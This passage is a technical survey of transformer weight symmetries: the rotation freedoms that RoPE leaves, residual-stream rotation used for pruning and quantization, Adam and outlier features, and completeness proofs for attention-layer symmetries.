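RoPE, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2021, groups the k coordinates of each query and key into k/2 pairs and turns each pair like the hand of a clock. At position i, a pair with frequency θ has turned through the angle iθ. Let R(α) be the rotation matrix with rows (cos α, −sin α) and (sin α, cos α). A query pair a = (a_1, a_2) at position i and a key pair b = (b_1, b_2) at position j then contribute

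aR(iθ) (bR(jθ))^T = aR(nθ)b^T, with n = i − j.

Only the distance n matters, because turning both hands by the same angle leaves the angle between them unchanged. Multiplying out gives

cos(nθ)(a_1b_1 + a_2b_2) + sin(nθ)(a_2b_1 − a_1b_2).

At distance 0 this is the ordinary dot product. After a quarter turn, only the second bracket counts.

For the whole head, let R_n be the k×k matrix with one such rotation for each pair along its diagonal. The attention score is

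x̂_i W_Q R_n W_K^T x̂_j^T / √k.

The standard frequencies are θ_m = 10,000^(−2m/k), for m from 0 to k/2 − 1. With k = 64, the fastest pair completes a full rotation in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 47,000.

### Which changes still cancel

Replacing W_Q by W_Q U and W_K by W_K U^-T changes the R_n in the middle of the score to U R_n U^-1. For this to equal R_n at every distance n, U must commute with every R_n. At distance 0 any U works, because R_0 is the identity.

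In the last section's example, the query and key were both (2, 1), and U changed them to (7, 4) and (3, −4). Both pairs have a score of 5 at distance 0. When the key is rotated a quarter turn relative to the query, the original pair's score is 1·2 − 2·1 = 0 and the new pair's is 4·3 − 7·(−4) = 40, even though W_Q W_K^T is the same.

To find the matrices that work for a single pair, let J be the 90° rotation, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Because R(α) = cos α I + sin α J, a 2×2 matrix U commutes with the rotations only if it commutes with J. Setting UJ = JU forces U to have rows (e, f) and (−f, e), so U is a rotation combined with a scaling by √(e² + f²). U^-T is the same rotation with the inverse scaling, so the query and key rotate by the same angle and their lengths scale by reciprocal factors.

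U cannot mix two pairs with different frequencies. Suppose X is the 2×2 block of U that links pair m to pair l. Commuting requires

X R(nθ_l) = R(nθ_m) X,

and the same equation holds for −n. Since R(α) + R(−α) = 2 cos α I, adding the two equations gives cos(nθ_l) X = cos(nθ_m) X. At n = 1 the standard frequencies all have different cosines, so X must be zero.

If each pair is treated as one complex number, U multiplies each pair by its own nonzero complex number. Wang and Wang give the same group, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) derives it in a few lines. *Power law graph attention* (2026) notes that the underlying fact about commuting matrices is classical. The group includes RoPE's own rotations. For example, choosing U = R_5 has the same effect as counting positions from 5 instead of 0.

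Each complex number contains two real ones, so the query-key freedom of a head falls from k² dimensions to k. For k = 64, it falls from 4,096 to 64, and for k = 128, from 16,384 to 128. RoPE does not rotate the values, so the freedom in W_V and W_O still has k² dimensions.

Anyone testing this in code needs to know which coordinates form a pair. The four models examined in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) pair coordinate j with coordinate j + k/2, not with its neighbour, so a U built for neighbouring pairs would fail the numerical test.

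### A proof that nothing else works

In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran and colleagues prove that these are the only symmetries of a RoPE attention layer with generic weights. They assume that

- every W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O has full rank k, with k smaller than d
- no head's W_Q R_n W_K^T is zero at any distance, and at distance 0 its symmetric part is not zero either
- no two heads in a layer have the same W_Q R_n W_K^T at every distance.

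The symmetric part appears because a token at distance 0 attends to itself, and x̂ W_Q W_K^T x̂^T depends only on the symmetric part of W_Q W_K^T. If two such layers give the same output for every input sequence, they have the same number of heads. One layer can then be turned into the other by reordering the heads, applying one complex number per rotary pair to each head's queries and keys, and applying an invertible k×k matrix to each head's values and outputs.

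The proof subtracts one layer from the other to get a combined layer whose output is always zero. Multiplying out the softmax denominators turns this output into a sum of exponentials of polynomials, multiplied by simpler terms. Exponentials cannot cancel each other if their exponents differ by more than a constant. Tran and colleagues use this fact and a long combinatorial argument to show that each head must have a partner in the other layer with the same W_V W_O and the same W_Q R_n W_K^T at every distance n. They then separate the frequencies to show that partners differ by one rotation and scaling per coordinate pair.

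The theorem covers a single attention layer without biases or a causal mask, and it allows any vectors as input. In a full transformer, earlier layers restrict which vectors can reach the attention layer.

### One cosine and one sine matrix per frequency

The separation of frequencies also reveals the invariants. Let Q_m and K_m be the two columns of W_Q and of W_K that belong to pair m. Then

W_Q R_n W_K^T = Σ_m [cos(nθ_m) C_m + sin(nθ_m) S_m],

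where C_m = Q_m K_m^T and S_m = Q_m J K_m^T. The allowed changes multiply Q_m by a 2×2 matrix U_m and K_m^T by its inverse. Since U_m commutes with J, both C_m and S_m stay the same.

The scores also determine each of these d×d matrices separately. The cosines and sines vary differently with distance, so knowing W_Q R_n W_K^T at any k consecutive distances is enough to solve for all the matrices. So this step still works with a causal mask, which hides later tokens.

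A RoPE head with k = 64 has 32 cosine matrices and 32 sine matrices, each of rank at most 2, whereas a head of the same size without RoPE has one invariant query-key matrix of rank at most 64. In the RoPE head, W_Q W_K^T is the sum of the cosine matrices.

C_m and S_m are not independent, because the complex matrix C_m + iS_m has rank one, so it is a complex column times a complex row. The matrix determines that column and row up to one nonzero complex number, which is the freedom found above.

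For a particular query token and key token, pair m contributes

r cos(nθ_m − φ)

to the score, where r is the length of the query pair times the length of the key pair, and φ is the angle between them. Both are invariant. The first measures how strongly the pair can affect the score for these two tokens, and φ/θ_m is the distance at which it raises the score most, up to whole turns. Without RoPE, U could change both.

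Yao and colleagues conclude that the length of a whole key and the cosine between two whole keys still depend on the choice of U, because different coordinate pairs can have different scale factors. Within a single coordinate pair, the angle between two keys and the ratio of their lengths do not depend on U.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* ranks query coordinates by the size of their weights in W_Q to estimate how useful each one is. The same caution applies to this ranking, because rescaling a pair changes its position in the ranking without changing the model. Using the product of the Frobenius norms of Q_m and K_m would avoid the problem.

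### Why W_Q W_K^T alone can mislead

In a RoPE model, the unrotated product W_Q W_K^T gives a token's score with itself, but it may be a poor guide to the token's scores with others. For example, if d = k = 2 and W_Q and W_K are both the identity, the product is also the identity. Ignoring the division by √k, if θ = 1, an identical token three positions back has its score multiplied by cos 3 ≈ −0.99. The rotation therefore makes that score negative, even though the product alone would make tokens attend to others like themselves.

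If θ is 0.00013 instead, roughly the slowest frequency for k = 64, an identical token a thousand positions back still keeps 99 percent of its score. The product is the same in both cases, so it predicts the score well for slow pairs but poorly for fast ones.

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, tested how much trained models rely on each head's sine matrices, which can be deleted without changing W_Q W_K^T. Li deleted them one head at a time in Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B, and measured the loss on induction, the task of continuing a repeated random sequence. In each model, the most damaging deletion was in one of the two heads that attend most strongly to the previous token. It raised the induction loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. Deletions in at least 92 percent of heads made almost no difference.

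Li also trained small two-layer models with a penalty that made W_Q W_K^T almost perfectly symmetric. These models still developed heads that attend to the previous token, using the sine matrices. A symmetric product gives two tokens the same score whichever of them is the query, so it seems unable to tell the previous token from the next one. With a penalty on the sine matrices instead, the models learned induction with cosines alone but took about 1.4 times as long. Trained models can therefore depend heavily on their sine matrices even though other solutions exist.

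The same paper states that inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse leaves "every observable" unchanged. This holds for the spectrum of W_Q W_K^T, which most of the paper analyses, but not for the attention scores under RoPE.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, reduces a head's dependence on distance to one number, ρ. It is the average of

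‖W_Q R_n W_K^T − W_Q W_K^T‖² / ‖W_Q W_K^T‖²

over distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length, with Frobenius norms. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with a low ρ tended to score higher on induction (rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74). The ten strongest induction heads in each model were all in the lowest 7 to 30 percent. This makes sense if induction heads search for matching content wherever it occurs. Many other heads also have a low ρ, so it can narrow a search for induction heads but cannot identify them.

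Bento then applied YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, only to the half of Mistral-7B's heads with the highest ρ. This raised perplexity on 512-token texts from 7.6 to 12.9, while applying YaRN to every head raised it to 19.4. Leaving the low-ρ heads unchanged therefore limited the increase, but the texts fit within the model's original context length, so the test could not show a benefit.

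### Other position schemes and slow frequencies

Sinusoidal and learned absolute encodings add a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. They put nothing between W_Q and W_K in the attention score, so every invertible U still cancels. ALiBi also keeps the full freedom, even though it uses relative distance. It subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to the distance between the tokens, and this penalty does not involve W_Q or W_K.

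According to Li, Pythia models rotate only 25 percent of the coordinates of each query and key, while Llama-3-8B rotates all of them. Unrotated coordinates have frequency zero, so any invertible matrix can mix them with each other, but the cosine argument above rules out mixing them with rotated ones.

| Position scheme | Query-key freedom per head | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute or ALiBi | any invertible k×k matrix | 4,096 | 16,384 |
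| RoPE on a quarter of the coordinates | any invertible matrix on the unrotated coordinates, one complex number per rotated pair | 2,320 | 9,248 |
| RoPE on all coordinates | one complex number per pair | 64 | 128 |

Grouped-query attention has one set of these freedoms for each shared key head, while DeepSeek's compressed attention has one set per layer for its shared rotary coordinates. Query-key normalisation restricts the pairs further. If the learned gains within a pair differ in size, only quarter turns preserve the scores, and the gains must be swapped where necessary.

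The freedom would be larger if some pairs shared a frequency. Yao and colleagues note that any invertible m×m complex matrix can mix m pairs that have the same frequency. Two such pairs would have 8 free dimensions instead of 4.

Very slow frequencies have a similar effect over short distances. With k = 64, the eight slowest pairs turn by at most 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, over 100 tokens. On a 100-token prompt, a moderate change that mixes their 16 coordinates changes the scores only a little. The exact freedom in these coordinates has 16 dimensions, while the approximate freedom has 256. Over 10,000 tokens, the fastest of the eight pairs turns by 10 radians, and the approximation no longer holds.

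Such a change could pass a loose numerical test on short text, but it would fail one in double precision because even the slowest pair turns by about 0.001 radians in ten tokens.

### Does less symmetry make RoPE more expressive?

Tran and colleagues infer from their theorem that attention with RoPE can represent a strictly larger class of functions than attention with sinusoidal position encodings or no position encodings. They suggest this helps explain RoPE's popularity.

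The inference is right if "larger" refers to dimension. Heads with and without RoPE have the same number of weights, so the kind with fewer redundant directions has more directions that affect the function. With d = 4,096 and k = 128, W_Q and W_K together have about 1.049 million entries. Subtracting the redundant dimensions leaves about 1.032 million without RoPE and 1.048 million with it, an increase of only 1.6 percent.

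A fully rotated RoPE head can copy a plain attention head exactly only if all the scores are zero. An exact copy needs the same query-key matrix at every distance, and a combination of cosines and sines with nonzero frequencies is constant only if it is zero. Dimension pairs that rotate slowly can approximate a plain head over limited distances, but neither class of functions contains the other.

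The number of free dimensions is also a poor guide to usefulness. Replacing R_n with an arbitrary fixed matrix for each distance would generally leave only one free dimension, the overall scale. The modified model would be more expressive than one with RoPE by this measure, but there is no reason to expect it to be a better language model.

Studies of RoPE's frequencies point to a different explanation. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go!*, found that models use fast pairs to attend by position and slow pairs to attend by meaning. They also showed that attention without position encoding cannot produce the same positional patterns. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) supports this finding with experiments in which heads' accuracy on positional and symbolic tasks depended on which frequencies they could use.

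The experiments by Tran and colleagues concern straight paths between trained models in weight space, so they do not test whether reduced symmetry makes RoPE work well. Two changes to RoPE provide more direct evidence. Leaving the slowest pairs unrotated increases the symmetry. Barbero and colleagues argue that this can improve attention by meaning, especially in longer contexts, and an experiment with Gemma 2B supported them. *LeRoPE* (2026) reports better language modelling when the frequencies are learned, which leaves the symmetry group the same as long as they remain distinct.

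## Rotating the residual stream

A rotation of the residual stream has to be the same throughout the model, unlike the changes inside an attention head. Any rotation or reflection of the d coordinates leaves the function of a typical RMSNorm model unchanged, so no coordinate should be special. But some coordinates are special in trained models, and much of the evidence suggests that the optimiser is the cause.

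### Why the rotation cancels

Write n(x) for RMSNorm without its gain:

n(x) = x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

where ε is RMSNorm's small stabilising constant. The learned gains form a diagonal matrix G, so a reader W produces n(x)GW. Gain folding replaces W by GW and sets every gain to one. In each block it applies to W_Q, W_K and W_V, or to W_in (W_gate and W_up in a gated block). The final gain goes into W_U.

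Now choose any R in O(d) and make two changes:

- Multiply every writer by R on the right, so that W_E, W_O and W_out become W_E R, W_O R and W_out R. Output biases and learned position embeddings change in the same way.
- Multiply every folded reader by R^T on the left, so that W becomes R^T W. Input biases stay as they are.

Everything that enters the stream now carries a factor R, so the stream is xR at every layer. A rotation keeps length, since ‖xR‖² = xRR^T x^T = ‖x‖². RMSNorm therefore divides by the same number as before, which gives n(xR) = n(x)R, and a reader produces

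n(xR)R^T W = n(x)RR^T W = n(x)W.

Queries, keys, values, neuron activations and logits do not change. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this for a whole network and call it computational invariance. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, describes the transformation as a coupled rotation of all the matrices that touch the stream.

For example, suppose d = 2, the stream is (7, 1), the gains are 2 and 1, and a reader has the single column (1, 1). The root mean square is 5, so the normalised vector is (1.4, 0.2) and the reader's output is 2·1.4 + 0.2 = 3. Folding the gains into the column gives (2, 1). If R has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the stream becomes (3.4, 6.2), whose root mean square is also 5, and the folded column becomes (0.4, 2.2). The output is still 0.68·0.4 + 1.24·2.2 = 3. Rotating the reader without folding gives about 1.46, because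 the gains then scale the rotated coordinates instead of the original ones.

Folding the gains is convenient but not essential. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) leaves them in place and multiplies each unfolded reader on the left by G^-1 R^T G, which works if no gain is zero.

Without normalisation, any invertible d×d matrix could replace R, with its inverse in the readers. RMSNorm allows only matrices that change every vector's length by the same factor, which are rotations or reflections times a positive number c. Multiplying all the writers by c multiplies the stream by c, and RMSNorm divides c out, so the readers need no rescaling.

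This joint rescaling is exact only when ε is zero, because it has the same effect as replacing ε by ε/c². The difference is negligible if the stream's entries are around 1. If they are around 0.02 and ε is 0.00001, c = 10 makes the normalised vector about 1.2 percent longer. Rotations are exact for any ε because they do not change ‖x‖².

### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

LayerNorm's mean subtraction multiplies x by C = I − 1^T 1/d, where 1 is the row vector of d ones. A rotation R must now also satisfy RC = CR, which holds only if 1R is 1 or −1. R must therefore keep or reverse the all-ones direction, but it can freely rotate the d − 1 directions perpendicular to it.

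LayerNorm also lets us add any multiple of the all-ones vector **1** to each row of a matrix that writes to the stream. This adds the same number to every entry of the stream, which has no effect because each LayerNorm subtracts the mean. LayerNorm creates a corresponding redundancy in W_Q, W_K and W_V, which read from the stream.

SliceGPT uses this redundancy to replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm. It multiplies the embedding, every writer and the output biases by C on the right, so the stream has zero mean at every layer and LayerNorm's mean subtraction does nothing. The standard deviation of a zero-mean vector equals its root mean square, so RMSNorm gives the same result once LayerNorm's gains and biases are folded into the readers. The model computes the same function as before, but any R in O(d) now works. After such a rotation, the model has to keep RMSNorm, because LayerNorm would remove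 the rotated stream's component along 1, which may carry information.

### Gains and shared matrices that break the symmetry

A gain can be folded into the weights when it comes just before a matrix that reads from the stream. Some models also normalise a block's output y before adding it to the stream. The block then adds n(y)G, where n is the normalisation without gains and G holds the gains, and there is no matrix between G and the stream to absorb G.

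The vectors n(y) lie on a sphere. The gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the coordinates, and rotating the stream tilts the ellipsoid. No choice of W_O and new gains can produce a tilted ellipsoid, because gains only stretch along coordinates. If the gains all have different magnitudes, only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates are still allowed. Coordinates can also rotate into each other if their gains have equal magnitude in every such norm. Allowing a general rotation would require replacing the gains with the full matrix GR, which changes the architecture.

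Tied embeddings cause a similar problem. In a tied model the unembedding is W_E^T, so the logits are n(x)GW_E^T, where G is the final gain. Rotating the stream changes W_E to W_E R and the unembedding to R^T W_E^T. If W_E has rank d, the logits stay the same only if the new final gain is R^T GR, which has to be diagonal because the model stores one gain per coordinate. If all the gains are equal, R^T GR = G and every rotation works. With gains of 2 and 1, a 45° rotation would need a matrix with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), which isn't diagonal. Keeping separate copies of the embedding and unembedding restores the full symmetry.

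*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) inserts rotations between layers and uses a tied, frozen unembedding. The rotations would have no effect if trainable weights could absorb them, and the frozen unembedding prevents this.

### What a rotation preserves

Rows of writers and columns of readers are covariant. If u is a neuron's output vector and w is a later neuron's folded input vector, they become uR and R^T w, and their inner product uw doesn't change. In the products of the attention matrices, the factors R and R^T end up on the outside:

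GW_Q W_K^T G → R^T (GW_Q W_K^T G) R

GW_V W_O → R^T (GW_V W_O) R

Both products therefore keep their eigenvalues and singular values, while their eigenvectors and singular vectors rotate with the stream. In a path from token to token, such as W_E GW_V W_O W_U with the final gain folded into W_U, every R cancels with an R^T, so every entry of the v×v matrix stays the same.

| Quantity, with gains folded | Rotation by R | All writers multiplied by c |
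|---|---|---|
| One coordinate of a stream vector | changes | multiplied by c |
| Inner product of a writer row and a reader column | same | multiplied by c |
| Inner product of two token embeddings | same | multiplied by c² |
| Eigenvalues and singular values of the QK product | same | same |
| Eigenvalues and singular values of the OV product | same | multiplied by c |
| Entries of W_E GW_V W_O W_U | same | multiplied by c² |

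Weight products computed without folding in the normalization gains can change while the model stays the same. Multiplying one gain by 10 and dividing the matching rows of W_Q, W_K and W_V by 10 leaves the model unchanged. If d = 2, both gains are one and W_Q W_K^T is the identity, this change turns the unfolded product into a diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and 1. Its singular values change from 1 and 1 to 1 and 0.01, although every attention score is the same. The folded product is the identity in both cases. The eigenvalues of the bilinear layers discussed earlier also depend on whether one folds in the gain. The folded eigenvalues are the ones to report, because the remaining exact changes to the layer's input are rotations, which preserve them. In a LayerNorm model, one should also centre the products.

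Residual stream coordinates carry no information that two models could share. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that the residual streams of nine separately trained Pythia-70m models differed by what looked like random rotations, so any comparison of models has to account for such rotations.

### Deleting directions and rounding numbers

Ashkboos and colleagues used the rotation to make models smaller. They ran sample text through a model, found the directions in which the stream had the most energy, and rotated the stream so that these directions became the first coordinates. Then they deleted the last coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. A simpler method that deleted the rows or columns with the smallest norms raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) into the thousands after a few deletions.

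The best directions differed between blocks, so SliceGPT uses a separate rotation for each block. The skip connection then needs an extra matrix to convert between neighbouring rotations, as in van Nierop's construction. Removing 25 percent of the coordinates raised perplexity from 3.32 to 4.60 in Llama-2 70B and from 9.33 to 9.68 in OPT 66B. Without further training, Llama-2 70B kept 96 percent of its accuracy on other tasks, OPT 66B kept 99 percent, and the much smaller Phi-2 kept 87 percent. All these losses come from the deletion, since rotation alone doesn't change the model's output.

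A direction with little energy can still matter to later layers. *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) therefore also measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction. With 30 percent of the coordinates of Llama 3.2 3B removed, the paper reports a perplexity of 30.1, compared with 57.2 for SliceGPT and 11.8 for the full model. The gain in task accuracy over SliceGPT was smaller, from 47.4 to 49.4 percent.

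*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) uses a rotation that makes rounding less harmful. Suppose one coordinate of a stream vector is 100 and the others are around 1. Fifteen evenly spaced levels from −100 to 100, about what 4-bit numbers allow, are roughly 14 apart, so all the values around 1 round to zero. QuaRot rotates the stream with a randomised Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude. With 4,096 coordinates that magnitude is 1/64, so the outlier adds or subtracts only about 1.6 at each coordinate, and the levels can be much closer together.

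QuaRot quantized the weights, activations and stored keys and values of Llama-2 70B to 4 bits, which raised its perplexity by at most 0.47 and kept 99 percent of its accuracy on other tasks. Rotating the residual stream adds no computation at run time, because the weights absorb the rotation. QuaRot has to apply some other rotations at run time, including those of the feedforward neurons, which the activation function prevents the weights from absorbing, and those of queries and keys, where RoPE prevents it.

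Later methods fit the rotation to the model. *DartQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for a 70-billion-parameter model in about three hours on one consumer graphics card. It separately reports a 47-fold speedup in GPU hours over existing methods for a model of that size. *PrismQuant* (2026) also folds the gains, then applies one shared rotation to the whole stream. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026), which describes a design for an 8-bit translation chip, reports that rotating the stream raised the ratio of signal to rounding noise from about 24 to 36 decibels and changed the chip's output from garbage to the exact reference translation. Equivalent weight settings can therefore behave very differently once rounded.

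### What outside queries cannot determine

The symmetry also limits what someone can learn about a model through its public interface. Carlini and colleagues devised an attack on W_U that needs only the model's outputs. Each logit vector has one entry per vocabulary item, but it is the product of a d-dimensional vector and W_U, so all logit vectors lie in a space of at most d dimensions. Collecting more than d of them and counting the large singular values reveals d. For less than $20, the attack recovered the whole projection matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an unknown d×d matrix, and confirmed their widths as 1,024 and 2,048.

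In an appendix, Carlini and colleagues prove that no number of queries can fully determine W_U. They construct a second model with a rotated stream and a different W_U that answers every query identically. The proof covers RMSNorm and LayerNorm (with the all-ones condition) and any value of ε. They also show, under some formal assumptions, that an unlimited attacker could determine W_U up to an unknown rotation, though their efficient algorithm determines it only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix. A rotation leaves about d²/2 numbers undetermined, or 8.4 million for d = 4,096.

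The construction changes the embedding and the unembedding separately. If an attacker knew that a model had tied embeddings and unequal final gains, this symmetry would hide only the order and signs of the coordinates.

### Why some coordinates stand out anyway

If training were equally likely to produce any rotated version of a model, a large feature would spread over all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its size in each. Tim Dettmers reported that certain coordinates in large language models instead hold values up to 20 times larger than those in any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, later found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates, out of 1,280, in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters.

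Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis, which needs no threshold. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if a few values are extreme. The coordinates of a randomly rotated vector look normally distributed, so an arbitrary basis should give about 3. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

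This is consistent with the symmetry, because the rotated models compute the same function even if training is more likely to reach some of them than others. A direction with very large values remains in every rotated version, since a rotation preserves the variance along the corresponding direction. Only its alignment with a stored coordinate is arbitrary. That alignment results from training, and whether it belongs in an explanation of the model is a separate question.

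Elhage and colleagues tested several possible causes of the outliers. LayerNorm treats coordinates individually, so they replaced it with an RMSNorm that had a single gain for all coordinates. The outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme. They also considered rounding error, since computers lose precision when adding numbers of very different sizes. But randomly rotating the trained model changed its loss of 3.02 by far less than a different random initialisation would.

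They then trained models with fixed rotations between the stream and the layers. In one version, every layer used the same rotation. By the cancellation above, this is an ordinary model in rotated coordinates. Consistent with this, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used. In the other version, every read and write had its own rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared. The outliers therefore seem to appear only when many layers share the same coordinates during training. Both versions trained as well as the original, so the model performs equally well without the outliers.

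That left Adam, the standard optimiser, as the main suspected cause. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount η, whatever the gradient's size. If the gradient is (0.8, 0.6), the step is η(1, 1), ignoring the sign. If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (1, 0), the step is η(1, 0), which points along the gradient. Adam therefore takes different steps in the two coordinate systems, while plain gradient descent takes the same step in both. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible.

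Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that Adam's updates commute only with rotations and reflections that reorder coordinates or flip their signs, while the updates of gradient descent and the newer optimiser Muon commute with all rotations and reflections. Singh studied rotations inside matrix products such as W_Q W_K^T. Two transformers that differed only by such rotations diverged at Adam's first step, and their QK products ended up 56 percent apart. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, prove the same restriction for low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen model. Both results confirm that Adam can favour particular coordinates, though neither concerns outliers in the residual stream.

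### Later tests of the optimiser explanation

In the most direct test, described in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, changing only the optimiser. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Caples and Neuhaus conclude that Adam is the primary cause.

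In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a broader set of tests on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule in the rotated basis and rotates the step back. Some runs used a modified softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator.

| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis |
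|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, one shared gain | modified | 140.0 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, one shared gain | modified | 5.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one shared gain | modified | 3.0 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | modified | 230.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | modified | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 188.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one shared gain | ordinary | 323.0 |

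The first three rows support the optimiser explanation, but the last three show that Adam's preference for coordinates is not the only cause. OrthoAdam removed the outliers only when combined with a shared gain and the modified softmax. With a separate gain for each coordinate, kurtosis was higher than under ordinary Adam. This may be because separate gains tie training to the stored coordinates whatever the optimiser does, since gradient descent adjusts G and W separately rather than their folded product.

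With the ordinary softmax, most of the remaining problem was in the first token, which many heads attend to when no other token is useful. In longer runs of this model, OrthoAdam alone reduced the kurtosis of later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but that of the first token fell only from 514.9 to 446.4. The SGD run in the table also used a shared gain and the modified softmax, so it doesn't show that SGD alone would be enough in a standard model. Caples and Neuhaus's result is less confounded, but their model is very small.

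Normalisation itself also contributes to outliers. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found outliers with every type of norm they tried, including one with no gains. They removed the norms and compensated by shrinking each block's output and controlling the attention scores in another way. At 1.2 billion parameters, this reduced kurtosis by up to four orders of magnitude at the same perplexity of 13.9, even with a version of Adam. In a smaller model, combining this design with an optimiser that does not treat each weight separately gave a perplexity of 14.87 after 8-bit rounding, compared with 63.4 for the standard design and Adam.

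*S2D* (2026) concludes from several of these studies that the extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of optimisation and that the model doesn't need them. There is good evidence that the model doesn't need them, since Kaul and colleagues also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a kurtosis of 3.0 instead of 351.9 and no loss in perplexity. But optimisation is too simple an explanation if it means Adam alone.

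Adam does seem to train better in some coordinate systems than in others. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained significantly worse after a rotation of its entire parameter space, and *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) also reports that global rotations hurt training. These rotations mix weights from different matrices and layers, whereas the rotations Elhage and colleagues used mixed only the residual stream's coordinates and did no harm. Adam's advantage therefore appears to depend on keeping certain weights separate, but not on which axes the residual stream uses.

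## Whether the list of symmetries is complete

The changes described so far all preserve a transformer's function, but there may be others that do. A quantity is invariant only with respect to a given list of symmetries. For example, the singular values of W_Q W_K^T are invariant under the symmetries inside attention heads, but moving factors between the normalisation gains and the weights changes them. An unlisted symmetry could likewise change any quantity that now appears invariant.

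Testing more transformations cannot show that the list is complete. Kozyra and Bronstein, whose software derives permutation symmetries from a model's code, point out that proving that every listed change preserves the model's function does not prove that every function-preserving change is listed. A completeness proof must show that whenever two weight settings compute the same function, a listed symmetry turns one into the other. Such proofs exist for single attention layers and for some multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers with an activation function between them.

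### One attention layer

In *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, Tran, Vo and colleagues proved completeness for an attention layer without biases or position encodings. They take two layers with the same output for every sequence of vectors, of every length, and assume that

- the head width k is at most d
- every QK product and every OV product has rank k
- no two heads in the same layer have the same QK product.

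The two layers can then differ only in the order of their heads and in two invertible k×k matrices per head, one between W_Q and W_K and the other between W_V and W_O. Random weights meet the rank and distinctness conditions with probability one. The version in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* also shows that the two layers must have the same number of heads.

The proof depends on the fact that heads with different QK products cannot cancel each other. Here A_i is head i's QK product, including the factor 1/√k, and B_i is its OV product. If the A_i are all different and the heads' outputs add up to zero on every sequence, then every B_i must be zero.

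Sequences with only two different tokens are enough to see why. Let the sequence contain x once and y = x + u twice. At x, head i gives the two copies of y a combined attention weight of

p_i = 2e^(s_i) / (1 + 2e^(s_i)), with s_i = xA_i u^T,

and its output is xB_i + p_i uB_i. A sequence containing only x gives Σ xB_i = 0, so what remains is

Σ_i p_i uB_i = 0.

If we multiply x by a number t and keep u fixed, each s_i becomes ts_i, so each p_i follows an S-shaped curve in t with its own steepness. For almost every x and u, the s_i are all different, and a combination of such curves is zero at every t only if all its coefficients are zero. Therefore uB_i = 0 for almost every u, so B_i = 0.

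The second copy of y is needed. With only one, the curves for s and −s add up to 1, so three heads with QK products A, −A and 0 could cancel on every sequence of this kind.

As in the RoPE proof, subtracting one layer from the other gives a layer that has twice as many heads and always outputs zero. If a QK product occurred in only one of the two layers, the matching OV product would be zero, which contradicts the rank assumption. Every head therefore has a counterpart in the other layer with the same QK and OV products, and full-rank factors of the same product differ only by an invertible k×k matrix.

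The theorem covers attention without a causal mask, but its conclusion also holds with one. The last token attends to the whole sequence even under a mask, and without position encodings, the order of the earlier tokens does not affect its output. Two masked layers that give the same outputs on every input must therefore also do so without their masks.

### From one layer to a whole model

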